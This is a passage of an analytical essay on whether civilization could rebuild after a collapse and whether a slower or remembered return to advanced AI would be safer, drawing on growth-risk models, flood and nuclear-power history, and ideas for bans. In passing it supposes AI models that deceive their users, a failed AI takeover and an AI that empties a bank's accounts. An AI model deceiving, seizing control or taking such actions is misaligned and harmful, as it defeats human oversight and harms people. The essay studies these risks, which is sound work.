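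I can't confidently rule out either view, but used-up fuels and ores seem unlikely to completely block a return to advanced computing if the collapse happens in the near future. Plenty of shallow coal remains, and charcoal, scrap metal and hydropower can partly replace the fuels and ores that have been used up.

 A collapse in a century or two, after people had mined most of that coal, would be a harder test.

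### How long might recovery take?

A society that fell back to hunting and gathering would have to go through three transitions to regain industry. Archaeology and history suggest roughly how long each would take.

| Transition | Typical time | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging to settled farming | 2,000 years | The Near East took about this long to go from early attempts to established agriculture |
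| Farming to a complex preindustrial society | 2,500 years | The growth of social complexity in 23 regional histories |
| Preindustrial to industrial society | 500 years | The falling share of workers in farming since about 1500 |

The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500 after allowing for uncertainty in each step. The true uncertainty is wider, because the three figures don't all come from one society and the last rests on an industrial revolution that began in one country and spread from there. The figures also cover only the time each transition takes once conditions are right. Modern humans lived for roughly 200,000 years before any of them took up farming, so the wait for the right conditions could be much longer than the transition.

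Rodriguez expected farming to return within years if the climate allowed it, and concentrated on the return of industry. She took 10,000 years as her best guess for how long an agricultural world would wait for an industrial revolution if history ran again, and 90,000 years as a pessimistic alternative. She then estimated how much faster or slower survivors would be than people starting with nothing:

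- resources and leftover goods together: 0.5 to 1.5 times as fast
- surviving knowledge: 1.1 to 2 times
- population growth: 1.1 to 3 times
- institutions and values: 5 to 10 times
- possible hostility to technology: 0.9 to 1 times

Multiplying the low figures gives about 2.7, and the high ones 90. Dividing 10,000 years by these products gives her best-case range of about 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 years by them gives her pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

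In this calculation, depletion and leftover goods together at worst halve the speed of recovery, and Rodriguez guesses that the goods would outweigh the depletion and speed recovery up. The assumption about institutions matters far more, because without it the best-case range becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. Rodriguez calls that assumption very speculative, and says unknown resource constraints are one reason she might be wrong. One reader of her draft expected a much faster recovery, with survivors of most collapses well into twentieth-century technology within ten years.

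Most of the collapses relevant here would leave farming and books intact, so survivors would only have to repeat the last transition, from farming to industry. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but it could buy machines and learn from countries that had already industrialized. Survivors would have books but no foreign suppliers. A reasonable guess is that they would need 50 to 500 years to regain basic industry, and longer to regain advanced chips. If scarce fuel halved their speed, basic industry would take 100 to 1,000 years.

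### What caused the collapse, and how long ago

A pandemic would leave the most behind because it would kill people without damaging buildings, machines, dams or fuel stores. The survivors would have far more of everything per person. *The Knowledge* assumes a disaster of this kind, and Rodriguez drew on it for her account of the materials survivors could use. Her guess that leftover goods would outweigh depletion may therefore be too optimistic for a war.

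Nuclear war would destroy many of the cities where machines and skilled workers are concentrated, and fires could consume refineries and fuel stores. Most of the steel would remain, though some would be contaminated or buried. Countries outside the war might keep working power stations and factories. Written science would probably survive better than the machines it describes. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries worldwide, 900,000 of them in countries without nuclear weapons. About 80,000 are in countries that would be unlikely to take part in a nuclear war and that have extremely dry regions, where paper can last for centuries.

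A collapse caused by resource shortages would be worse for rebuilders than either, because people would already have used the best fuels before it began. Blanco and colleagues assume something close to this in their simulations. In seven of their ten scenarios, only 10% to 35% of the original resources return after a collapse. They chose these figures to fit each scenario and did not base them on observation. Their model also treats resources as a single stock. After a real collapse, most of the iron might be available again but almost none of the oil, so a single percentage cannot show which stage of rebuilding would suffer. Each further collapse, as in Arepo's decay model, would make shortages worse.

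The length of the gap would affect each resource differently. In the first decades, survivors could use vehicles, generators, solar panels and stored fuel, and some people would still know how to repair them. After a century, most of the machines would be useful only as scrap or as models to copy, but forests would have grown back and much of the radioactivity from a war would have faded. After a thousand years, coal would still be in the ground and iron in the ruins, but most of the books outside dry places would have rotted. A long gap would therefore do more harm to knowledge than to raw materials, and people would need that knowledge to manage with poorer fuels.

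The date of the collapse matters too, because every decade of mining leaves less shallow coal. According to the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* gives this as a reason to stop using fossil fuels soon, so that some remain for people rebuilding after a disaster. In a post about recovery, MacAskill (2022) likewise made an exception for a world in which "we've used up all fossil fuels".

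Some people have considered buying coal mines to close them. *Should we buy coal mines?* estimates that a buyer might have to replace up to $330 million a year in federal royalties for the North Antelope Rochelle mine alone. This spending would do little for survivors of a collapse in the next few years, because they would have plenty of coal anyway. It could help after a much later collapse, but only if other companies did not mine the same amount elsewhere.

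## Would a slower return make advanced AI safer?

Scarce fuel could delay the return of industry by decades or centuries, but inherited models and methods could still make AI progress fast once people had computers again.

### A late start and a slow approach

Slow economic growth before AI exists postpones the start of AI development, whereas scarce chips and electricity would slow the development itself. Only slower development directly gives people more time to study warning signs, because they can't observe an AI system's failures until someone has built it.

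Suppose a model capable of taking over needs 1,000 times (an invented figure) as much compute as the first model that deceives its users. If compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the recent rate for notable models, developers would reach that level in about five years. If it doubled every two years, they would take about 20, giving researchers four times as long to work out why the earlier models were deceptive.

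Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a similar point about AI development in our own civilization. He thought slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly. Studying their alignment risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. A society still rebuilding steam engines would have no AI models to study at all.

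### Research that more people cannot speed up

The main argument that slow growth could help even before capable AI exists comes from Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*. He asked whether a world whose economy grew 1% a year would be more likely than one growing 4% to develop "friendly" AI, roughly what people now call aligned AI, before the unfriendly kind. He thought it would, because safety theory seemed to need a long series of insights, each building on the last, and extra researchers do little to speed that up. They can speed up unsafe AI much more, because its developers can build many pieces at once and fit them together. Yudkowsky also expected unsafe AI to benefit more from computing power.

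Suppose that safety needs 30 insights in a row, each taking a year however many people work on it, and that building advanced AI takes 30,000 person-years of work that people can divide freely. A rich world with 2,000 AI engineers finishes the AI in 15 years, when the safety theory is only half complete. A poorer world with 600 engineers takes 50 years, so the theory is ready 20 years before the AI. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the insights having to come one after another. If people could divide safety research just as freely, a poorer world would do both kinds of work more slowly and be no safer. *The basic argument*, a forum post, presents a similar view, in which growth brings forward both the dangers people create and the solutions to them.

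Several people who replied to Yudkowsky doubted that safety research is so hard to divide. One pointed out that institutions such as peer review already help many people share work that seems to need a single line of thought. Another thought chip development might be harder to speed up than safety research, because it already had as much money as it could use. Safety research had very little, so extra money from a growing economy could help it more. A third broke the argument into a long list of claims and put the chance that all of them were true below 1%. Yudkowsky answered that almost any event, even a moon landing, looks improbable if someone divides it into enough supposedly necessary steps.

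The argument suits the safety research of 2013 better than that of 2026. Yudkowsky had in mind a mathematical theory of how an AI could improve itself without changing its goals, whereas much of today's research consists of experiments on existing models, and many teams can run these at once. Some of the work has to happen in order, though. Developers have to release a model before they can learn how it fails in ordinary use, and they have to see a failure before they can test a fix for it.

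A late start could also help if people began thinking about alignment before they had powerful computers. Someone replying to Yudkowsky imagined that Charles Babbage had completed his mechanical computer in the nineteenth century. Programming, and then safety research, might have started much earlier, long before anyone had the computing power to build something dangerous. Rebuilders with old books could start even earlier, since they would know about the alignment problem before they had any computers.

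The plan for havens, where alignment researchers would live and work after a catastrophe, relies on its author's hope that a collapse might delay work on AI capabilities by decades or centuries while basic theoretical research continued. If 20 residents spent half their time on research for 150 years, they would do 1,500 person-years of work. A group of 2,000 full-time researchers would do more than that in one year. The havens would therefore add little if safety research mainly needs more people, but they could add a great deal if it needs a century of successive ideas that do not depend on experiments with large models.

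### Why AI developers want more time

In 2026, leaders of several AI companies came to think that even a short delay would be valuable. Dario Amodei of Anthropic believed that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed his call to slow down, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it pointed in the right direction. Earlier that week, an Anthropic researcher had resigned because he thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade.

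This is good evidence that experienced developers expect to learn a lot from more time with present models, but weaker evidence that one or two years would be enough. Lifland (2026), who works at a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years. He thought a delay that long would probably need an international agreement, because America's lead over China is much shorter.

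In a rebuilt world, scarce chips could provide those years without a treaty. They could also give the leading country more time to be careful. Suppose its closest rival has a tenth as much compute. The rival would reach the leader's present level in about 20 months if its compute grew 4.1-fold a year, but would need more than six and a half years if its compute doubled every two years. At the slower rate, the leader could stop for several years to investigate a dangerous model without losing its lead, as long as nobody stole the model or sold the rival more chips.

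How much safety the extra time would add depends on how productive safety research is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled an AI company that divides its compute between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. In the main scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, developing AI at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of permanently losing control of it. If the company first puts all its compute into safety research and then follows the same development path, finishing no more than a year late, the risk falls to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough to keep the monthly danger below a fixed limit.

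In this model, the company's compute quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can repeat the original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use some of the rest for safety. Rebuilders with few chips would not get this advantage, because the shortage that delayed them would also leave them little spare compute.

The other feature of Gan's model is more favourable to them. Safety knowledge grows with the share of compute that a company gives to safety research, whatever the total amount. At the same level of AI capability, a poor laboratory that uses 5% of its compute for safety learns as much each month as a rich one that does the same. If that were true, slower development would give people more safety knowledge by the time they reached each new level. But some safety experiments need a minimum amount of compute, which a poor laboratory might not have.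 Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

### The case for growing quickly

The most developed argument against slowness comes from economics. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start by observing that technology can make each year more dangerous while shortening the dangerous period. If a society has to pass through a risky level of technology, doing so twice as fast halves the years of exposure.

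They then add a government that can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. In their main model:

consumption = A × x

yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep rather than give up for safety. Both α and β are positive, so the risk rises with better technology and falls when people give up more consumption. Because β is larger than α, a society can use its growth to become safer without becoming poorer.

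The government chooses x to maximize people's present and future wellbeing, giving less weight to the distant future. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend a larger share on safety. If extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, the yearly risk rises at first, then falls fast enough to give civilization a real chance of surviving indefinitely. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve. They have proposed similar curves for pollution, which often rises as a country industrializes and falls once people can afford cleaner air.

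In a simulation with 2% annual growth and a yearly existential risk of about 0.1% today, civilization has roughly a 65% chance of long-run survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. The paper does not calculate the effect of slower growth, but the same formula implies that halving growth to 1% would at least double the total risk, cutting the chance of survival to 42% or less.

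Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly risk might then be much lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biological dangers of the past century again. If this happened enough times, they write, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version of the paper, concludes that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

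### Why the argument is weaker for AI

Those results mostly concern state risk, the danger of living with a technology such as nuclear weapons. Much of the danger from advanced AI may instead be transition risk, which comes from developing a technology whose behaviour nobody can yet predict.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model yearly transition risk as proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ but halves the number of years, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk, just as the danger in Russian roulette depends on how many times someone pulls the trigger, not how quickly. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. Yudkowsky's argument implies that ζ is above 1 for AI, because developers who rush have less time to learn from one system before they build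 the next.

A government that responds well to danger can change this result. Once it is sacrificing consumption for safety, faster growth lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β / (γ − 1), where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With the simulation's values (β = 2 and γ = 1.5), that limit is 5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this is not a thorough study of transition risk. Their formula lets one safety measure protect against several risky experiments at once, which is realistic for monitoring sewage for new diseases but not for safety equipment that every laboratory needs.

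Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from building AI isn't fixed and depends heavily on how developers train and test their systems and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. If he is right, a slower pace helps only when people spend the extra time on that work. A company that trains its models more slowly because it cannot get chips, but releases each one without testing it, gains very little safety.

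Timing is another problem for the economic argument. In *Existential risk and economic growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of the model, one reader noticed that faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first 100 years, even though it lowered the risk in the long run. If advanced AI arrives within that century, people could go extinct before they become rich enough to buy the extra safety.

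### Would poverty make people less careful?

Rebuilders with little money might still prefer cheaper food or electricity to tests of an AI system that seems to work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model supports this concern, because safety is a luxury in it. But present experience suggests that wealth is not enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of the world economy. They think this probably greatly understates everything people give up for safety. Still, even a world ten times poorer could afford to spend far more than $100 million a year if its governments wanted to.

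Competition may matter more than poverty. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman argued that governments can spend heavily on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich their citizens are. This fear can drive poor countries to do the same. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after a war that killed more than 20 million of its people. China tested one in 1964, three years after the end of a famine that killed tens of millions.

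Slow growth could make such competition worse. Some people who replied to Yudkowsky thought stagnation would make societies more bitter and less willing to cooperate, or would push democracies to take risks with technology to restore growth. Another pointed out that a cold war between America and China would slow economic growth but speed up research on technologies with military uses. A rebuilt world might therefore have weak growth and a well-funded AI race at the same time.

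Scarcity could also leave fewer countries able to take part. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build AGI. In the model, giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the size of the market. So even if scarcity delayed AI, it might not make the competition to build it safer.

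### The cost of waiting

A slower return to advanced AI also allows more time for some other disaster to happen first. If a rebuilt society has a 0.2% chance of collapsing again each year, its chance of collapsing during a 50-year delay is 1 − 0.998^50, or about 9.5%.

Civilization would probably recover from another collapse, however. If it has a 95% chance of recovering and each attempt at advanced AI has a 10% risk of losing the long-term future, the total risk after another collapse is 14.5%. The 50-year delay then makes up for the extra danger if it lowers the present attempt's risk from 10% to just over 9.5%. That seems achievable with 50 years of useful safety research, though another collapse could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

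A delay does much more harm if the other dangers could end humanity directly. At the 0.1% yearly existential risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, 50 extra years add a risk of about 4.9%. To offset this, the delay would have to cut the AI risk from 10% to about 5.4%.

The risk added by a slower return also depends on when the extra years come. For a society with 1850s technology, 50 more years might carry only about a 0.006% risk of extinction from a natural disaster, at the rate of one extinction per 870,000 years. People could not yet destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so a delay at that stage can add fairly little existential risk. A slow approach to AI would do more for AI safety, but it would probably happen after people had rebuilt those weapons, when extra years expose them to the most danger from other technologies.

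This danger could encourage people to hurry. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum post, finds that an AI risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish decision makers who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. People who grew up among the ruins of one collapse and feared another might take the gamble sooner.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs delay by its effect on people who are already alive and would otherwise die. He leaves out the question of what timing would minimize existential risk. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes his conclusion that it would often be best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Scarcity would tend to do the opposite, slowing AI most in the early years, when there was little to study, and easing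 as the chip industry grew and the models became dangerous.

### When slower AI would be safer

An example with invented numbers shows how much the risk of catastrophe depends on whether scarcity also slows safety research. Suppose rebuilders develop ten generations of AI models over either 10 or 30 years. Before any protection, each new generation adds 0.02 to the total hazard, and each year of using AI adds another 0.005. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).

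| Progress in safety research | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 29.5% |
| Halves the danger every 5 years at either pace | 13.3% | 8.9% |
| Halves it every 5 years at the fast pace, every 15 at the slow one | 13.3% | 17.9% |

If safety research makes no progress, slower development only adds years of exposure to the danger. If safety research continues at full speed while AI development slows, the risk falls by a third. But if scarcity slows both equally, the slower path is more dangerous. In this example, tripling the development time helps only if safety researchers can still halve the danger in a little under nine years.

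Whether they could do that would depend on what was holding them back. Researchers who mainly needed time to think, or to watch existing models fail, would lose little from a shortage of new chips, especially if they had inherited old models to study. Researchers who needed a lot of compute would be slowed as much as everyone else, and perhaps more if governments reserved the few available chips for military AI.

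A late return to computers therefore seems unlikely to change AI risk much unless people use the wait to develop safety theory. A slow return of powerful chips could help considerably if researchers already had capable models and the leading developer had no close rival. It would probably make matters worse in a tense world where safety researchers could not get chips and people were also rebuilding nuclear and biological weapons.

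## Would the memory of the catastrophe make people more careful?

Extra time before advanced AI would help rebuilders only if they spent it on safety, and they might be more willing to do that if they remembered the collapse. MacAskill gives this as one reason a second attempt could be safer than the first. Survivors might treat the disaster as a warning, build more cautious institutions, and keep some knowledge of what went wrong.

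They would also have physical evidence. The reader of his draft who expected people to search old records for profitable ideas thought it would be obvious very early that the previous civilization had reached something like AGI. That reader believed this would radically change how governments approached AI, and would plausibly make the problem easier the second time.

Knowing the risks of AI early could help because governments may accept limits more easily before anyone has much to lose from them. The first time, companies had already invested heavily in AI when most governments started to discuss limits.

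A collapse in late 2026 would leave weaker evidence. Archaeologists would find data centres, chips and many predictions about AGI, but no AGI and no catastrophe caused by it. Rebuilders could take the warnings of 2026 seriously or dismiss them as an old society's fears about something that never happened.

### Did past pandemics prepare anyone for Covid-19?

One person discussing MacAskill's draft did not think the 1918 influenza pandemic had made the world any better prepared for Covid-19. A commenter called Simon replied that the response to Covid-19 was probably better than it would have been without earlier pandemics, and pointed to how quickly scientists developed vaccines.

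Recent outbreaks contributed more to the vaccines than the 1918 flu did. Researchers already knew a lot about coronaviruses because of SARS, which broke out in 2002, and MERS, which appeared in 2012. After a MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea changed its rules to allow emergency approval of new tests, and it was testing for Covid-19 on a large scale within weeks. The people who applied these lessons had often learned them first-hand.

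Specialists can remember a catastrophe for longer than the public does. In 1976, an influenza virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic appeared at an American army base. Health officials feared a repeat and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, some people developed a rare nerve disorder after the injection, and the government stopped the programme within three months. Doctors still remembered the danger after 58 years, but acting on that memory made the public trust them less.

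In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill calls the warning effect of a catastrophe "real but also limited". He thinks the world is not much better prepared for another pandemic than it was before Covid-19. He thinks it is worse off in some ways, because pandemics have become more political and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen. OscarD also expects a small effect, and thinks it could reverse if countries became more suspicious and combative after the collapse.

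That possibility matters because the losses could be larger than the gains. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik guessed that a future with an AGI race might be 10% to 1,000% worse than a future where nations developed AGI slowly and cautiously. He thought the future had more room to get worse than to get better. If he is right, a memory equally likely to make countries more careful or more hostile would do harm on average.

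### About 25 years of caution after a flood

The best measurement of how long a disaster changes people's behaviour comes from Czech towns and villages. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845 on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. They measured the height above the nearest watercourse of 1,293 settlements, some in the Vltava's catchment and some elsewhere in the country. Then they compared settlements founded in the 25 years before a flood with those founded in the two 25-year periods after it.

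In the first 25 years after a flood, people founded settlements on higher ground. In the next 25, they built about as low as they had before the flood. A larger dataset showed no significant change over the 50 years after that. The researchers think caution depended on living witnesses. Chronicles still described the floods, but they did not seem to affect where ordinary people chose to live.

Some of the evidence is less clear. People outside the Vltava's catchment also moved uphill, and by more than people inside it. Fanta and colleagues explain that many of the floods also struck other parts of central Europe, so they had no unaffected region for comparison. They also checked 252 settlements in valleys with mapped flood zones. Overall, people were not significantly less likely to build in those zones after a flood than before one. But over the centuries, the proportion building there in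 the years before floods rose, while the proportion building there in the years after floods stayed roughly level.

The founders may also have remembered the danger and accepted it. They needed water every day, whereas an extreme flood came once in several generations. As the population grew, there was also less safe land to build on. People in a rebuilt society might likewise know exactly what their ancestors had feared about AI and still decide that better medicine and cheaper goods were worth a danger nobody alive had seen.

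If survivors need at least 50 years to regain basic industry, and longer to make advanced chips, nearly everyone deciding what to do about AI will have been born after the collapse. Most decision-makers would remember the collapse only if the setback lasted about ten years, so the memory would be strongest after the mildest collapses.

Even strong caution might not make up for the harm a collapse does to humanity's long-term prospects. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first run carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, and that the rerun would carry a 10% risk without special caution and 5% with it. If caution has a one-in-four chance of lasting until people develop advanced AI, the rerun's average risk is 8.75%. If the chance of recovering from the collapse is 95%, the rerun's risk would have to be about 5.3% for humanity's prospects to be as good as they were in the first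 run. Caution would have to last in about 95% of cases to bring the average risk that low.

### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Some caution has lasted much longer than 25 years. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki is one possible reason, and fear of retaliation is another. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, where its opponents had none, which suggests that moral and political objections mattered too. But the Soviet Union supported both opponents, so retaliation was still possible.

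Countries showed this restraint far more in using nuclear weapons than in building them. The world had roughly 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. A rebuilt world might similarly agree never to let AI systems launch weapons, while its largest countries raced to make those systems more capable.

It is also too early to know whether the restraint will outlast the people who saw the bombings. The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki are now over 85 on average. They have spent decades telling schools, governments and the United Nations what happened to them, and nobody can fully replace them.

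Nuclear power is a closer comparison with AI because people want it for everyday use. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) compared countries before and after the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986. They found that growth in nuclear power plants fell immediately and stayed lower, mainly because of democracies. In the US and western Europe, the slowdown has lasted for most of the four decades since, much longer than the single generation of caution after the Czech floods.

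Chernobyl was probably not the only cause. American utilities had already stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, and Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats the accident as one factor among several. Global nuclear capacity kept rising after 1986, though more slowly, according to GZERO Media (2026).

People who profited from the fear of nuclear power also helped spread it. Makarin and colleagues, whose results are preliminary, found that American fossil-fuel companies gave more to political campaigns after Chernobyl. Members of Congress who received more of this money were more likely to vote against nuclear power, a link that did not exist before the accident. Newspapers that carried more fossil-fuel advertising began publishing more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against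 nuclear energy, but not more likely to raise other public safety issues. An earlier version of the work, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), reported a larger slowdown in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves.

Caution about AI might last longer if some of its supporters had a financial reason to oppose AI. Workers afraid of losing their jobs and companies whose products AI would replace could keep campaigning against it long after the public had stopped thinking about the collapse. But they would oppose the AI that threatened their income, which might not be the AI most likely to cause a catastrophe.

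The caution after Chernobyl was partly counterproductive. Democracies built fewer new reactors but still needed electricity, so they kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and Makarin and colleagues found that such plants have more accidents. They also estimate that air pollution from the fossil fuels burned in place of new reactors took about 318 million years of life worldwide. They warn against taking that number literally, and they could not measure how many lives were saved by having fewer reactors. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that stopped developers from training new models but let everyone keep using inherited ones, whose safety nobody could properly check.

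The countries with the most direct experience were not always the most cautious. Ukraine, where the Chernobyl plant stands, had huge anti-nuclear protests in 1989. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* explains that the protests were so large because people associated the reactors with Soviet rule. After independence, the country badly needed the electricity, and people in the impoverished 1990s worried more about finding food. Nuclear power later supplied more than half of Ukraine's electricity. The Kennan Institute noted that countries nearer the site seem less affected by the memory of the disaster.

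Reactions to the 2011 Fukushima accident were similarly uneven. Germany closed several reactors that year and its last three in 2023. Japan shut down all of its roughly 50 reactors but had restarted 14 by 2025, the year its government dropped the aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible. Japan has little fuel of its own, and its need for electricity overcame much of its caution within 14 years. Survivors of a collapse would be far poorer than Japan, so they might find a useful but risky technology even harder to refuse.

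### Rules that outlasted the witnesses

People have sometimes obeyed a warning long after most of those who gave it had died. A tsunami killed nearly everyone in the Japanese fishing village of Aneyoshi in 1896, and another in 1933 killed nearly everyone who had resettled the shore. The few survivors moved uphill and put up a stone with a warning not to build below it. In 2011, another tsunami stopped about 100 metres short of the stone. Many other towns on that coast also had old warning stones, but people built below them.

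Markers may at least determine which disasters people remember. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* identifies 16 major floods in those two years, but only one, the Magdalena Flood, survived in public memory. A likely reason is that German towns recorded it with flood marks and plaques on well-known buildings, while people in Prague set no marks for another of the floods. Chroniclers may also have made it famous by writing about it more dramatically than the rest. But people find it much easier to remember a flood's name than to give up a convenient building site because of it.

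Laws and permanent organizations have done more than memory to keep people careful. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, the government built dams and barriers and put standards of protection into law. Regional water boards, some of which date from the Middle Ages, collect their own taxes to maintain the dikes. Dutch engineers born decades after the flood still check the dikes because it is part of their job.

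A rebuilt society would need this kind of caution, but the caution depends on an institution that survives the disaster, as the Dutch state survived the flood. A collapse would destroy most governments, and whatever replaced them might spend several generations without any AI to regulate. A regulator with no AI to inspect would soon lose its funding. If survivors kept any institution responsible for this caution, it would probably be one with other work to do, such as a university or a church.

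The rule would also have to be exact. Fanta and colleagues think the founders of Czech settlements knew they should build higher but did not know where the flood zone ended, because nobody passed that information on systematically before modern planning. A flood mark preserves that information by showing how high the water came, but AI has no equivalent. "Train no model with more than 10^25 operations" is clear enough to enforce, but developers with better methods could build a dangerous model below the limit. A broader rule, such as "Do not build dangerous AI", would never go out of date, but every developer could claim to be obeying it.

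According to Fanta and colleagues, a warning fades unless people repeat it about once a generation. Visible accidents with early AI systems could remind a rebuilt civilization of the danger. A recent accident, such as an AI emptying a bank's accounts, would probably frighten legislators more than a collapse that AI caused in their great-grandparents' time.

### What survivors would blame

A failed AI takeover would give the clearest warning, but only if people knew it had happened. To someone in a distant town, a blackout followed by nuclear explosions would look the same whether an AI system or an enemy general had caused them. The evidence would be in computer logs, which might not survive. Governments that had relied on the AI systems responsible would also have a strong motive to blame someone else.

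People who did know might still disagree about what to do next. Some would conclude nobody should build advanced AI again. Others would blame one careless company or one country and think they could do better.

A nuclear war could make people want AI more. If fear of losing the AI race had started the war, as in OscarD's scenario, the losing country's descendants could conclude that AI races cause wars and that countries should agree not to have them, or that their country lost everything because it was too slow. People still remembered the First World War clearly when the Second began less than 21 years later. Most British and French voters had wanted above all to avoid another war, while many Germans had believed that traitors cost them victory and that the country should rearm.

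People whose grandparents had survived a pandemic that killed most of the population would want AI for medicine, and they might see a system that could design vaccines as their best protection. If someone had used AI to make the pathogen, survivors would have good reason to restrict AI in biology, but they might never learn that AI was involved. Even with working laboratories and intelligence agencies, investigators have not settled where the Covid-19 virus came from. An asteroid impact or a supervolcano eruption would give people no reason to fear technology, since more of it might have saved them.

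A collapse caused by AI is therefore the kind most likely to make people careful about AI, but it may also be the kind least likely to both happen and leave survivors. For collapses with other causes, it is very uncertain whether the memory would make people more or less careful about AI.

### The old world as a golden age

The survivors' descendants might care less about how the old civilization ended than about how well its people had lived. Children in a poor farming village would hear about heated houses, painless surgery and machines that could answer almost any question, and the ruined cities would support these stories.

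European kings mostly wanted to restore Rome's power, though historians did study why it fell. Charlemagne had himself crowned emperor in Rome in 800, more than 300 years after the last emperor there lost his throne, and later rulers used the title until 1806. In the fifteenth century, Italian scholars searched monasteries for Roman manuscripts to learn to write, build and govern as well as the Romans had.

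If a rebuilt society admired ours, it might see advanced AI as the greatest of our lost achievements, or as the one we had almost completed. A government might then try to build it out of national pride, as the Americans and Soviets did with spaceflight. Pride would give that government little reason to be careful, especially if a neighbouring country had the same ambition.

Stories about a golden age can also include a warning. In Plato's tale of Atlantis, the gods decide to punish a rich and powerful people who have become greedy. But storytellers can blame almost anything for the fall. A few centuries after our civilization collapsed, they could as easily blame aeroplanes, cities or sexual freedom as AI.

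### A lasting ban on AI

The strongest form of caution would be a permanent ban on advanced AI. For the first decades or centuries nobody would have to enforce it, because nobody could make the chips. Once chip-making returned, inspectors could start with the factories, which are large, expensive and few. They could also look for data centres by their electricity use. Both tasks would be easiest while only one or two regions could make advanced chips.

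Inherited models would be harder to control. A computer as powerful as the best of the late 1990s could slowly run a small open model from 2026. To stop people using inherited models, a government would have to restrict fairly ordinary computers or find every surviving copy of the weights. It might reasonably allow these models and ban only the training of new ones.

A religious ban on advanced AI could need fewer inspectors than a secular one, since believers watch one another and teach the rule to their children. Jewish dietary laws have lasted for more than 2,000 years, mostly without a state to enforce them. But those laws work for the people who keep them even if everyone else eats pork, while a ban on advanced AI could fail everywhere because of one country, or perhaps one company, that did not share the belief.

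Suppose ten countries can make advanced chips, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking the ban in any year. The chance that at least one breaks it within a century is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With two such countries it is about 18%. The numbers are invented, and real countries would influence one another, but a ban would be much safer if few countries could make the chips.

Secret violations would be one danger. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. Foreign competition would be another. Japan's Tokugawa rulers kept tight control of gun-making for more than two centuries, while the country was at peace and mostly closed to foreigners. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese lords hurried to buy modern weapons.

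A ban that failed late could leave people in more danger than no ban. If the capacity of ordinary computers kept doubling every two years, it would be about 33 million times greater after 50 years (2^25). Whoever broke the ban could then go almost directly to a very capable model, without years of weaker ones to learn from. Safety researchers would have had nothing realistic to study in the meantime, and a secret project could not easily ask outsiders to check its work. Letting licensed researchers train small models would reduce this problem, but it would also preserve the skills a violator would need.

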